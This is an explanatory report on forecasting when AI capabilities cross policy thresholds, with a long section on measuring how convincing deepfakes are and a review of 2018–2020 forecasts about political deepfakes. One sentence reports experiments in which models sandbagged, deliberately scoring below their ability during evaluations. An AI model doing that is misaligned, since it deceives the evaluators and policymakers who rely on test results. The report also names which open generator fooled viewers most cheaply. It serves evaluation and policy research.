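# Forecasting When AI Capabilities Cross Thresholds That Matter for Policy

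## How a test score can lead to a policy decision

AI capability forecasting is the attempt to predict when artificial intelligence systems will be able to do a given thing, and how well. Governments and AI companies want such forecasts because some abilities call for a response, such as a new law or a limit on who may use a system. These abilities include helping an untrained person handle a dangerous virus, breaking into defended computer networks, and making deepfakes that viewers cannot tell from genuine recordings. Deepfakes are images, videos or audio recordings that AI has made or altered so that they appear to show a real person or event.

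Most of the available evidence comes from tests. Researchers give a set of tasks to a model, the trained program at the core of an AI system, and publish its score. To base a decision on that score, policymakers must infer what the system can do outside the test, who could use it, for what, and with what result, and any of these inferences could be wrong.

### Terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses GPQA as its worked example. GPQA has 448 graduate-level science questions, and experts with doctorates answer about 65% of them correctly. A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the best systems all score near the maximum, so that it no longer separates them.

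Most benchmark scores serve as a *proxy*, an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. The economist Susan Athey gave an example at a 2019 Stanford workshop, which *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarises. Researchers who want to know whether an education programme raises earnings cannot wait ten years to find out, so they look for an early measure that predicts earnings. Athey warned that improving the early measure can work directly against the long-term outcome.

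A *dual-use capability* is an ability that serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a model that helps scientists develop medicines but might also help terrorists develop toxins. *Uplift* is how much better a person does at a task with an AI system than with the tools they already had. If 20 of 100 students finish a laboratory exercise using a search engine, and 30 of 100 comparable students finish it using a search engine and a chatbot, the uplift is ten percentage points.

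A *capability threshold* is a stated level of AI capability that is supposed to trigger some action. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons of mass destruction. The wording appears in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of company safety policies. A *risk threshold* is a stated level of probable harm that someone has judged unacceptable. Koessler and her co-authors report that in American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

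Neither kind of threshold can prompt a response until somebody can tell that a system has crossed it. The *trigger* is the observable result that counts as crossing the threshold and sets off the agreed response. For a threshold about novices and viruses, the trigger might be a trial in which novices with the model complete a set procedure twice as often as novices without it.

### Five steps from score to response

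The whole argument has five steps, here with an invented example:

1. A score: a model solves 60 of 100 hacking exercises.
2. A task: the model can find and exploit flaws in real software.
3. An actor: a small criminal gang can now break into hospital networks, which it could not do before.
4. A harm: more hospitals lose access to their records.
5. A response: the developer restricts the model, or the government pays hospitals to repair their systems.

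A test score can understate what a model can do if *elicitation* is weak. Elicitation means the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to get a model's best performance. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured this effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far more tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) than testers normally allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they raised the limit from the usual 64,000 or so tokens per attempt to five million, and they let the models submit answers repeatedly. Performance kept rising well past the usual budgets on several benchmarks, including the hacking tests and FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems.

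Newer models generally reached higher scores at the large budgets, so a small fixed budget can understate a new model's ability more than an old one's. A forecaster who draws a trend line through fixed-budget scores may therefore expect models to cross a threshold later than they will. However, in half of the main runs and all the hacking runs, the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer was right. That resembles real hacking, where an intruder knows when he has got in, but someone growing a virus may wait weeks to learn that a step has failed.

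Published research has a similar problem, because academic papers often test models that newer ones have overtaken. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. By their main estimate, the median paper's model trailed the best one then available by 10.45 points on a capability index. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. That estimate relies on guessed test dates; among the 746 papers that give test dates, the median gap was 3.52 points. A legislator who reads that "AI cannot do X" may therefore be reading about a weaker model tested without tools. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so nobody knows how many of the conclusions would change.

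A score can also be too high because of contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test questions, or close copies, in its training data and so answers partly from memory. This risk is common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), in which 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, found that 42.6% reuse material from earlier benchmarks. Only 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so a reader often cannot tell whether a small difference between two models is real. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which models scored too low because they performed below their ability during evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging.

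Even a sound score may not show that the system can do the task. That depends on the test's *construct validity*, psychologists' term for the degree to which a test measures what its users take it to measure. Salaudeen and colleagues find that GPQA, a respected benchmark, supports only the narrowest claim people base on it, that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The claim that a model can answer specialised questions across the sciences needs more evidence, since the test leaves out medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. The score gives almost no support to the claim that a model reasons like a graduate.

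Many benchmarks share this weakness. Bean's team found that fewer than 10% use complete real-world tasks, and that 47.8% of the definitions given are of concepts whose meaning experts dispute. Even a well-made test can miss what matters in use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers retrained language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, even though their benchmark scores hardly changed.

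### The actor's distance to harm

How much a task matters depends on who wants it done. Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains this with ladders and gates in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. A gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. Its height represents how difficult the outcome is to achieve, not how bad it would be. The ladder is everything the actor can use to reach the gate, including expertise, money, materials, staff, equipment and access. Every actor starts with some rungs, and AI may add others. The distance to harm is the gap that remains between the top of the ladder and the gate.

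A model that scores well on questions about uranium enrichment is almost no help to a novice who has no centrifuges or fissile material. A state with nuclear scientists, industry and civilian reactors may lack only some specialised know-how, which the same answers could supply. But more resources do not always mean more uplift. Basic laboratory advice that helps a student may be useless to a state laboratory whose staff already know it.

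Musheno therefore wants evaluators to establish six things, which amount to these questions:

1. What is the harmful outcome, and where does its threshold lie?
2. Who is the actor, and what does that actor already have?
3. Which bottleneck does the model remove or weaken?
4. How much does that change the speed, scale, reliability, concealment or expertise involved?
5. Which human tasks and physical obstacles remain?
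6. Could the same capability also strengthen the defence?

A benchmark score alone is not enough to answer any of these questions. The ladder is also slightly misleading, because it suggests that any rung brings the actor closer. One resource often cannot replace another. Advice, for example, cannot make up for missing uranium. Which score to look at also depends on the actor. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at large token budgets are informative about well-resourced actors, and results at small budgets about misuse by people with less money.

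### From harm to response

An actor who could cause harm may never try, or may meet a good defence. According to Koessler and colleagues, the risk depends partly on how many malicious actors there are, how able and willing they are to cause harm, and how prepared society is. In 2024 they found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and rarely how likely that was. Thresholds set this way can be too strict.

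One way to set a capability threshold is to start from the harm. A company or regulator first states how much risk is too much, then maps the paths from a capability to the harm, and finally sets the threshold at the level of capability where the risk would pass that limit. Day-to-day decisions use the capability threshold because testers can measure capabilities more reliably than anyone can estimate risks. The mapping is the weak point because it will always leave out some paths for a general-purpose technology.

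The response can still fail if it has no usable trigger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that Anthropic had defined one threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, with a fairly precise quantity but had not indicated how it would measure that quantity. The company's other capability thresholds had no numbers. A response may also address the wrong obstacle. If synthetic DNA is the hardest thing for a would-be attacker to get, screening DNA orders may reduce the risk more than restricting the chatbot.

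### Lead time and the two forecasts

*Lead time* (*L*) is the time between the decision to act and the policy taking effect. If a capability arrives at date *T* and the harm begins after a further delay *D*, the decision has to come no later than *T* + *D* − *L*. Suppose a law takes 24 months to come into effect and misuse begins six months after the capability appears. Legislators must then decide 18 months before any system has the capability, when there can be no record of the harm. A company that can restrict its own model within a day can decide much later, unless it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), which nobody can recall.

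Policymakers with long lead times therefore need a forecast of when systems will reach a given score. They also need a *conditional forecast*, which estimates how likely one event is if another happens, in this case how likely serious harm is if systems reach that score. Suppose forecasters put the chance of reaching one score in time at 90%, and the chance of serious harm if that happens at 5%. The chance of harm by that route is 4.5%. For another capability the figures might be 30% and 50%, which gives 15%. If the harms and lead times are equal, the second capability deserves attention first, even though systems are less likely to reach its score in time. Extending a benchmark curve helps estimate only the chance of reaching a score, not the chance of harm if systems reach it.

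Governments can do harm by acting too early or too late, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". The best systems improve from month to month, but major laws usually take years and evidence about harm arrives slowly. Governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, restrict safe systems, or deprive defenders of useful tools. Losing those tools matters most where finding a flaw and repairing it take the same skill. Governments that wait for conclusive evidence leave people exposed in the meantime, and may then legislate in a hurry.

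Some companies try to avoid the dilemma with if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure once a model reaches a stated capability. These commitments move the debate about what to do to an earlier date, but the safeguard still takes just as long to build, so a company that starts work only when a model reaches the capability may still be late.

### The 2021 proposal for continuous monitoring

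In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic, argued that AI kept surprising governments because they had no steady supply of information about it. Deepfakes were one of their examples. Researchers had been developing the underlying techniques for years and already had a score for the quality of synthetic images, so officials could have followed the progress and considered the consequences before the tools spread.

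Whittlestone and Clark distinguished measurement, which means gathering information that reduces uncertainty, from monitoring, or measuring continually. Gender Shades, a 2018 study, was a single audit that found commercial face-analysis systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to test such systems continually. They also wanted officials to follow benchmark results, research publications and the inputs to AI, including computing power, data and funding.

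Whittlestone and Clark had several uses in mind, including early warning. A burst of research on using AI to attack computer systems might prompt a government to spend more on defending them. Language models had become more capable as more computing power went into them, so tracking where companies used large amounts of it could show who was about to have a powerful system. Whittlestone and Clark also proposed combining signs of progress with measures of social impact, which would help with the conditional forecast. They acknowledged that many of those measures did not exist yet and that governments might have to pay to develop them.

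They advised governments to start with small pilots, such as competitions to find weaknesses in widely used vision systems, or a national record of harm from AI. Outside researchers could do part of the work, but governments should set the aims and keep the core data. They feared that a measurement office might have no connection to the officials who make decisions, so they recommended tying each pilot to a policy question that a particular department wanted answered.

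Whittlestone and Clark predicted that without such monitoring, companies would deploy harmful systems that governments lacked the tools to address, and surprised policymakers would pass hurried and poorly informed laws. They also expected private interests to pay for measurement that suited them. They gave no dates or probabilities, so these predictions are hard to score. They imagined governments testing what an ordinary customer could buy, but Anthropic has gone further by giving the UK AI Security Institute versions of its Mythos Preview model specifically for evaluation.

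## Measuring how convincing deepfakes are

Whittlestone and Clark thought officials could have anticipated deepfakes by tracking a score for the quality of synthetic images. The usual score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how closely a large batch of generated images resembles a large batch of real ones. But people see deepfakes one at a time, and a deepfake usually shows a specific person. Psychologists and computer scientists have therefore run tests in which people or detection programs try to tell fakes from genuine recordings. These tests come closer to measuring deception than FID does, although most use strangers' faces, short clips, and viewers who know that some are fake.

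### Fréchet Inception Distance

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, devised FID to check whether their image generators were improving during training. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the real images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception-v3, a neural network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 object classes of the ImageNet collection.
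2. Ignore the network's classification and record the output of its last pooling layer, which gives 2,048 numbers, or features, for each image.
3. For each batch, compute the mean of every feature and the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and which features vary together.
4. Treat each batch as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of points with that mean and covariance, and compute the distance between the two clouds.

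The formula is:

FID = ‖*m*₁ − *m*₂‖² + Tr(*C*₁ + *C*₂ − 2√(*C*₁*C*₂))

Here *m*₁ and *C*₁ are the means and covariances of the real images, and *m*₂ and *C*₂ are those of the generated ones. The first term is the squared distance between the means. The second term grows as the clouds differ more in width or shape. In it, √ is the matrix square root and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

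With a single feature, the formula reduces to (*m*₁ − *m*₂)² + (*s*₁ − *s*₂)², where *m* is the mean and *s* is the standard deviation. Suppose the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated ones have mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The distance is 1 + 1 = 2, with half coming from the difference in means and half from the difference in standard deviations.

Heusel's team tested FID by distorting celebrity portraits with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and the score rose steadily as the distortion increased. Developers can therefore reasonably use FID to compare two versions of a generator on the same data.

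FID is a poor guide to whether a fake will fool anyone, as the one-feature example shows. A generator that made only flawless portraits of one politician, all with a feature value of 1, would have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0. Its distance from the real images would again be 2, the same as for the generator whose images scatter too widely. A generator whose images all had the value −1 or +1, half of each, would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its distance would be 0, although real images spread over the whole range. FID combines realism and variety in one score, but a forger needs little variety. A low FID on a crowd of invented faces also doesn't show that the generator can reproduce one chosen face.

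In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) showed more than 1,000 paid participants a mix of real images and images from 41 generators, and collected 207,000 judgements of real or fake. No automated metric, including FID, correlated strongly with those judgements. Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, fooled people most often on three of the four image collections, but FID often ranked them behind GANs, an older type of generator that learns by competing against a detector. Part of the problem is the Inception network, which FID uses to compare images. The parts of a portrait that influenced the score were typically not on the person's face. Rankings agreed much better with human judgement when the team replaced Inception with a newer network, DINOv2.

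An earlier human test, *HYPE* (2019), found a rank correlation of −0.029 between FID and people's judgements of realism, where −1 would mean perfect agreement. The comparison must have covered few models, since a rival metric's correlation of −0.609 was not statistically significant either. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of AI progress from Stanford University, used FID to show policy readers how image generation was advancing. It warned that human tests, though slower and more expensive, might matter more as generators improved. Researchers still use FID widely, often without examining its limits, according to *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026).

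*What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) explains how FID can rise, which means a worse score, while the images themselves improve. The paper compares the output of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, with COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. When the generator was given more steps per image, a separate score of individual image quality improved, but FID got worse. Two thirds of the increase in FID lay along a single direction in the feature space, which runs from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject. The generator was moving towards simpler compositions than those of everyday photographs, which would matter little to someone forging a portrait.

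The video version of the measure, the Fréchet Video Distance, can also give a good score to a clip whose frames look good individually but do not fit together. It takes its features from a network for recognising actions, and Lee and Kim describe earlier experiments in which the distance barely rose when researchers added flicker to real videos.

### Hits, false alarms and two summary measures

Tests on people use two basic measures. The hit rate (*H*) is the share of fakes that the viewer calls fake, and the false-alarm rate (*F*) is the share of real items that the viewer calls fake. Reports of such tests often give only the hit rate, which on its own shows very little about how well viewers can tell fakes from real items.

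Suppose two content moderators each look at 100 fakes and 100 real videos, and each catches 80 of the fakes. Anna also calls 80 of the real videos fake, and Ben calls 20 of them fake. Anna cannot tell the difference at all; she just says "fake" most of the time. Psychologists separate ability from habit with a measure called sensitivity, or *d′*:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(80%) is 0.84 and *z*(20%) is −0.84. Anna's *d′* is 0.84 − 0.84 = 0, and Ben's is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. Somebody with a *d′* of 1 who leans neither way gets about 69% of answers correct. Most people lean towards "real", a habit psychologists call truth bias.

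Detection programs usually give each item a suspicion score instead of a verdict, and someone must decide how high a score counts as fake. A lower cut-off catches more fakes but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every cut-off, and the area under it, the AUROC, summarises the program's performance in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real item. Say three fakes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three real videos score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The fake scores higher in seven of the nine pairings of a fake with a real video, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a program below 0.5 tends to give real videos higher suspicion scores than fakes. Many papers multiply the AUROC by 100, so 0.78 appears as 78.

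### How well people do

In *As Good as a Coin Toss* (2024), Cooke, Edwards and colleagues tested 1,276 North American adults on images, sound recordings, silent videos and videos with sound. Participants scrolled through the items at their normal browsing pace in a survey that imitated a social media feed. They got no feedback and did not know what share of the items was synthetic. All the fakes came from publicly available tools. Participants were right 51.2% of the time. They recognised 64.6% of the authentic items and 38.8% of the synthetic ones, so their false-alarm rate was 35.4% and their *d′* only about 0.09.

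Accuracy was lowest for images, at 49.4%, and within images it was lower for human faces (46.6%) than for landscapes (54.7%). Accuracy rose from 50.7% to 55.9% when the same clips came with their audio. But for clips with sound, participants chose among four answers (synthetic picture, synthetic audio, both or neither), so 50% is not an obvious chance level. Older people did worse, and people who said they knew a lot about deepfakes did no better than the rest. The imitation feed had no comments or source names, and participants could not look anything up, so Cooke and colleagues measured what people can perceive, which is only part of how they decide what to believe.

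*Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Florida study with two much larger samples. The researchers asked 2,203 students to rate 200 faces each, half of them real and half generated by StyleGAN2, on a scale from 1 (fake) to 10 (real). The average AUROC was 0.53. When the researchers converted the ratings into verdicts of real or fake, the students had called 31% of the fake faces and 33% of the real ones fake. A detection program correctly classified 97% of each kind.

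With videos, by contrast, people did better than the detection programs. A second group of 1,901 students watched 70 ten-second clips of people talking, half of them deepfakes, and reached an average AUROC of 0.67. The better of two detection programs caught 83% of the fake videos, against 50% for the students, but it also called 86% of the real videos fake, against 25% for the students. These rates give a *d′* of −0.13 for the program and 0.67 for the students. The university's own account, *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans*, suggests that viewers noticed small inconsistencies in movement, expression and timing, which the Fréchet Video Distance may hardly register.

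The results appeared in January 2026, but StyleGAN2, the video collection and the video detectors all date from around 2020. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the best generators or detectors now in use perform.

In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) asked 172 people aged 18 to 30 to judge both faces and voices. The synthetic faces came from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, and the synthetic voices were ElevenLabs clones of real speakers. Participants saw each face for 2.75 seconds and could play each voice once. They classified 65.48% of the faces correctly (*d′* = 0.85), but only 53.95% of the voices (*d′* = 0.20). They were about as confident with voices as with faces, but their confidence with voices poorly predicted whether they were right. Skill at one task explained only about 2% of the variation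 in skill at the other, so a result for faces cannot be assumed to hold for voices.

These young adults judged faces far more accurately than the Florida students, even though Firefly is the newer kind of generator. They had seen labelled examples first, which may have helped. Still, newer generators do not necessarily produce more convincing fakes.

Other work on cloned voices distinguishes between whether a clone sounds human and whether it sounds like the right person. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised an AI voice as AI only about 60% of the time. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people judge cloned voices to be human more often than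 real ones, as earlier research had found with some synthetic faces. It found that clones sounded realistic, but no more human than real voices.

### DF26

*DF26: We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest benchmark in this field. The benchmark contains 271 real clips and 2,420 synthetic ones from seven generators, four commercial and three open for anyone to download. Every clip lasts five seconds, has no sound, and shows one person speaking to a camera, an interviewer or an audience. The team had an AI model write a description of each real clip and gave it to the generators so that the fakes would match the real clips in content. With the open generators, they also made clips that start from the first frame of the real video.

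About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged samples from DF26 and two other collections. They caught 52.6% of the DF26 fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% in the other collections. They called only 24.0% of the real DF26 clips fake, and someone guessing at that rate would catch 24% of the fakes. It is therefore misleading for Shykula and colleagues to call 52.6% near chance. Averaging the results for real and fake clips gives 64.3% correct, and *d′* is about 0.77. That is above zero, the value for guessing, but well below the 1.35 that the same calculation gives for CelebDF++, one of the other collections.

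The subtitle does hold for one generator. When LTX 2.3 started from a real first frame, people identified its clips as fake 25.2% of the time, almost exactly the rate at which they mistook genuine video for fake. Grok Imagine 1.0 was the easiest to detect, with 76.5% of its clips identified. An average over seven generators hides this range, which matters because a forger can choose the most convincing generator.

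General quality rankings did not predict which generator that would be. Grok Imagine had the highest rating of the seven on the leaderboard of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and HunyuanVideo 1.5 had the lowest. Yet among clips made from text alone, people caught Grok's most often and HunyuanVideo's least often, at 42.7%, a gap of 34 points. Each figure is based on only about 100 to 130 answers, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance.

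The table compares the human results. The *d′* values come from the overall hit and false-alarm rates, except in the two rows on Ivory's study.

| Study | Items | Fakes caught | Real items called fake | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooke and colleagues | All media, in an imitation feed | 38.8% | 35.4% | 0.09 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | Still faces | 31% | 33% | −0.06 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | Ten-second videos | 50% | 25% | 0.67 |
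| Ivory and colleagues | Still faces | 57% | 26% | 0.85 |
| Ivory and colleagues | Voice clones | 51% | 44% | 0.20 |
| Shykula and colleagues | Five-second silent videos | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.77 |

In four of the six rows, the hit rate is between 50% and 57%, while *d′* ranges from 0.20 to 0.85. The rows do not form a trend over time, because the studies used different viewers, materials and time limits.

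### People against detection programs

Shykula and colleagues also ran nine detection programs on DF26. All nine had been trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of altered faces. One had an AUROC of 94.3 on CelebDF++ but 49.8 on DF26. The best, GenD-PE, reached 69.7 on DF26. Under the bell-curve assumption behind *d′*, the students' *d′* of 0.77 is equivalent to an AUROC of about 71, so the students and the best program performed about equally well.

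Much of the programs' failure was due to old training data. Retraining GenD-PE on a small set of clips from a single newer generator, HunyuanVideo, raised its AUROC to at least 93.1 on three of the four commercial systems, none of which it had been trained on. On the fourth, Kling 3.0, it stayed at about 70. Retraining on a different generator hardly changed the average, and retraining on a third lowered it. A published detector score can therefore become too high or too low within months.

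People still detect deepfakes better than programs do in lower-quality footage. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared the two. The researchers began the work after they made a deepfake of an American judge chopping wood, at his request, and detection programs failed to spot it. They then asked volunteers to film themselves at home doing ordinary things such as drinking coffee, and made deepfakes from the footage with public face-swapping tools. On these videos, 100 people averaged 78.4% accuracy, while 95 detection programs averaged 53.7%. On DF40, a standard benchmark with clearer views of the face, another 100 people averaged 74.3% and the programs averaged 61.0%.

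These are averages over many programs, some of them weak. Pooling the programs' scores raised their accuracy to 86.9% on DF40, but only to 60.7% on the home videos. Pooling people's answers gave 89.0% on DF40 and 92.8% on the home videos. When people's pooled answers were confidently wrong, they had usually mistaken a good fake for a real video, whereas the pooled programs' confident errors were all real videos labelled as fake. Combining people and programs eliminated confident errors and raised accuracy on DF40 to 94.1%, but on the home videos it was no more accurate than people alone.

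The fakes in that study were face swaps in genuine recordings. DF26 clips are entirely synthetic, except for the opening frame in some, and on those clips people did no better than the best program. The human advantage may be specific to face swaps, or to footage that the programs handle poorly, and policymakers should not count on it lasting.

### What a deepfake threshold would have to specify

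None of these results could serve as a capability threshold as it stands, because each holds only under the conditions of its own study. The claim "AI can make deepfakes that people cannot detect" was already true of still faces in the Florida study, but it is false of most DF26 generators. A usable threshold would need to specify at least the following.

**Medium and length.** A still face, a voice on the telephone and a video with sound are different problems, as the gap between faces and voices in Ivory and colleagues' study shows. A longer clip gives the generator more chances to make a mistake and the viewer more time to notice one. A silent five-second clip is also too short to convey a false confession or an order to transfer money.

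The threshold should specify a fake of someone the audience knows, because a political deepfake has to pass as that person. Most detection tests use strangers, so viewers have nothing to compare the fake with. AI-generated still images can already largely pass as familiar people. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports the finding in its title. The evidence for video is weaker. DF26's most convincing clips start from a real frame of the person, as a forger might, but nobody asked the students whether the speaker still looked and moved like that person. The threshold should also state how much genuine material the forger starts with, since a head of government has hours of speech online and a private citizen may have almost none.

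How convincing a deepfake is depends partly on its audience. Students at technical universities are not typical voters, and Cooke and colleagues found that older people did worse, especially when there was sound. Their participants were also right more often on recordings in a language they spoke (54.5%) than on those in a foreign one (51.3%).

**Viewing conditions.** People in a laboratory know that they are looking for fakes. In *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, Josephs, Fosco and Oliva tested four features of ordinary browsing: rare fakes, brief clips, low video quality and distracted viewers. Each made people worse at spotting deepfakes. When fakes are rare, most of the clips that viewers flag may also be genuine. Suppose one clip in 1,000 is fake, and viewers perform as the students did on DF26. Out of 100,000 clips, they would flag about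 53 fakes and 24,000 genuine videos, so fewer than one flagged clip in 400 would be fake. With so many genuine videos mistaken for fakes, a politician could more easily dismiss a real recording.

**Cost and skill.** Film studios could fake a speech long before AI, so what matters for policy is how many people can now do it and how much money, equipment and training they need. For DF26, Shykula and colleagues recorded what it took to make the clips. The version of LTX 2.3 that fooled the students took about three minutes per clip on one high-end data-centre chip, and anyone can download it. Wan 2.2, another open generator, took 33 minutes. The team left out official statements because of restrictions on the paid platform they used to access the commercial systems, so anyone setting a threshold should also specify whether it covers what a generator can do or what its owner allows.

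A complete threshold might require that a person with no special training, using public tools and spending less than $50, can make a 30-second video with sound of any senior politician, and that adults who know the politician have a *d′* below 0.3 when watching on a phone in a feed where one clip in 20 is fake. The trigger would be a trial in which the whole 95% confidence interval for *d′* lies below 0.3. Such a trial has to be large. With 100 answers about fakes and 100 about real clips, the margin of error near *d′* = 0 is about ±0.35, so even a perfect forgery would probably not meet the trigger. With 1,000 of each, the margin is about ±0.11, or wider if a few viewers or clips supply most of the answers. Because only one clip in 20 is fake, getting 1,000 answers about fakes requires 20,000 answers in all.

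The right threshold for *d′* depends on the harm. A fraudster who phones 20 employees in a cloned voice, with a 10% chance of convincing each, has an 88% chance of convincing at least one if the calls succeed or fail independently, so a fake can be dangerous even when most people see through it. A fake public video of a politician can fail even if it fools most viewers at first, because one viewer who spots the forgery can warn the rest, provided that they hear the warning in time and believe it. A threshold for fraud would therefore need to be set at a much higher *d′* than one for broadcast propaganda, when fakes are still fairly easy to detect.

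## Forecasts of political deepfakes, 2018 to 2020, and what followed

Between 2018 and 2020, several researchers tried to forecast how deepfakes would affect politics. The word dated only from late 2017 and hardly anyone had used the technology in a campaign, so they had to infer the social effects from technical progress. Enough elections have now passed to check their forecasts.

Their forecasts covered what the best tools could make (capability), who could get those tools and at what cost (access), what people would do with them (use), and whether votes, money or trust would change as a result (effect). A forecaster can be right about capability and access but badly wrong about effect.

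### The 2018 wager

In June 2018 Rebecca Crootof, a law researcher at Yale, bet that a deepfake would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world before the end of the year. Tim Hwang, who directed an initiative on AI ethics and governance at Harvard and MIT, took the other side. Under the terms, which Political Wire quoted from *Wired*, the video had to be generated by machine-learning software, show someone doing or saying something they had not, and get more than two million views before being debunked. Other researchers joined in, according to *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018). The "yes" camp would win Manhattan cocktails and the "no" camp tropical tiki drinks.

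Hwang himself made the argument for "yes". Software could already simulate Barack Obama's voice or a video of Donald Trump, and people seemed to have an obvious financial interest in using it. "Why haven't we seen it yet?" he asked. When people have a tool and a motive but don't use the tool, there is probably another reason, such as the cost or an easier way to get the same result.

No known video met the terms, so the "no" side won. In mid-2019 Valley News reported that AI-generated videos had not yet caused a political scandal in the United States. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Meme Warfare* (2021) found that they had not shaped any major world event either.

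The wager was a poor test of the technology, because Crootof needed every condition to hold at once. In May 2019 somebody slowed down a recording of Nancy Pelosi, then House Speaker, to make her seem drunk. Biometric Update reported that one tweet of the video had more than 6.3 million views by the end of July. That was three times the audience the wager required, but the video came too late and involved no AI. A fake far cruder than a deepfake could reach millions, which suggests that poor image quality was not what had kept deepfakes out of politics.

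### Clark's testimony to Congress

Jack Clark, who later co-wrote the 2021 proposal for government monitoring of AI, was OpenAI's policy director when he testified before the House Intelligence Committee on 13 June 2019. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019), he predicted that convincing fakes would become easier to make. He explained that most faking means transferring a pattern from one set of data to another, such as making one person's voice sound like someone else's. He expected researchers to keep improving these methods for speech translation, medicine and engineering, and forgers to borrow them. He also expected the tools to spread because AI developers usually publish their code. While preparing his testimony, he found free online programs for training a deepfake system in a web browser.

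Clark was less definite about how deepfakes would be used and what effect they would have. He worried that people would run cheap campaigns to deepen social divisions or destabilise politics, but he gave no dates or probabilities. He also saw signs of people distrusting genuine recordings, and cited the suspicion around a government video in Gabon before an attempted coup.

His main proposal was for the federal government to bring academics, companies and officials together to agree on shared measures of how good the generators were and how well existing systems could tell their output from reality. "We don't know!" he wrote of both. Researchers had several automatic scores for generated media, but no standard ones, and he doubted that standards would emerge. He wanted the government to help maintain the shared measures so that officials could fit their policies to what the technology could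 do now and what it would probably do next. He also asked for a permanent team inside government to measure AI progress in areas that matter for national security, because AI usually advances faster than policymakers respond.

OpenAI had just run into the problem Clark described. It was releasing its text generator GPT-2 in stages, smallest version first, because it feared misuse. Clark admitted that the company did not know how to gather systematic evidence of that threat. A standard score would have provided only part of that evidence, because it measures how good the fakes are, not whether anyone is using them.

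### Hwang's forecasts of 2020

Two years after the wager, Hwang set out his views at length. Hwang (2020), in *Deepfakes*, a report for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, argued that the most popular tools would become the easiest to detect. His reasoning went like this:

1. Developers build a technique such as face-swapping into an app that anyone can use.
2. Users fill the internet with its output.
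3. Researchers train detection programs on those examples.
4. Platforms use the programs to find and remove the fakes.

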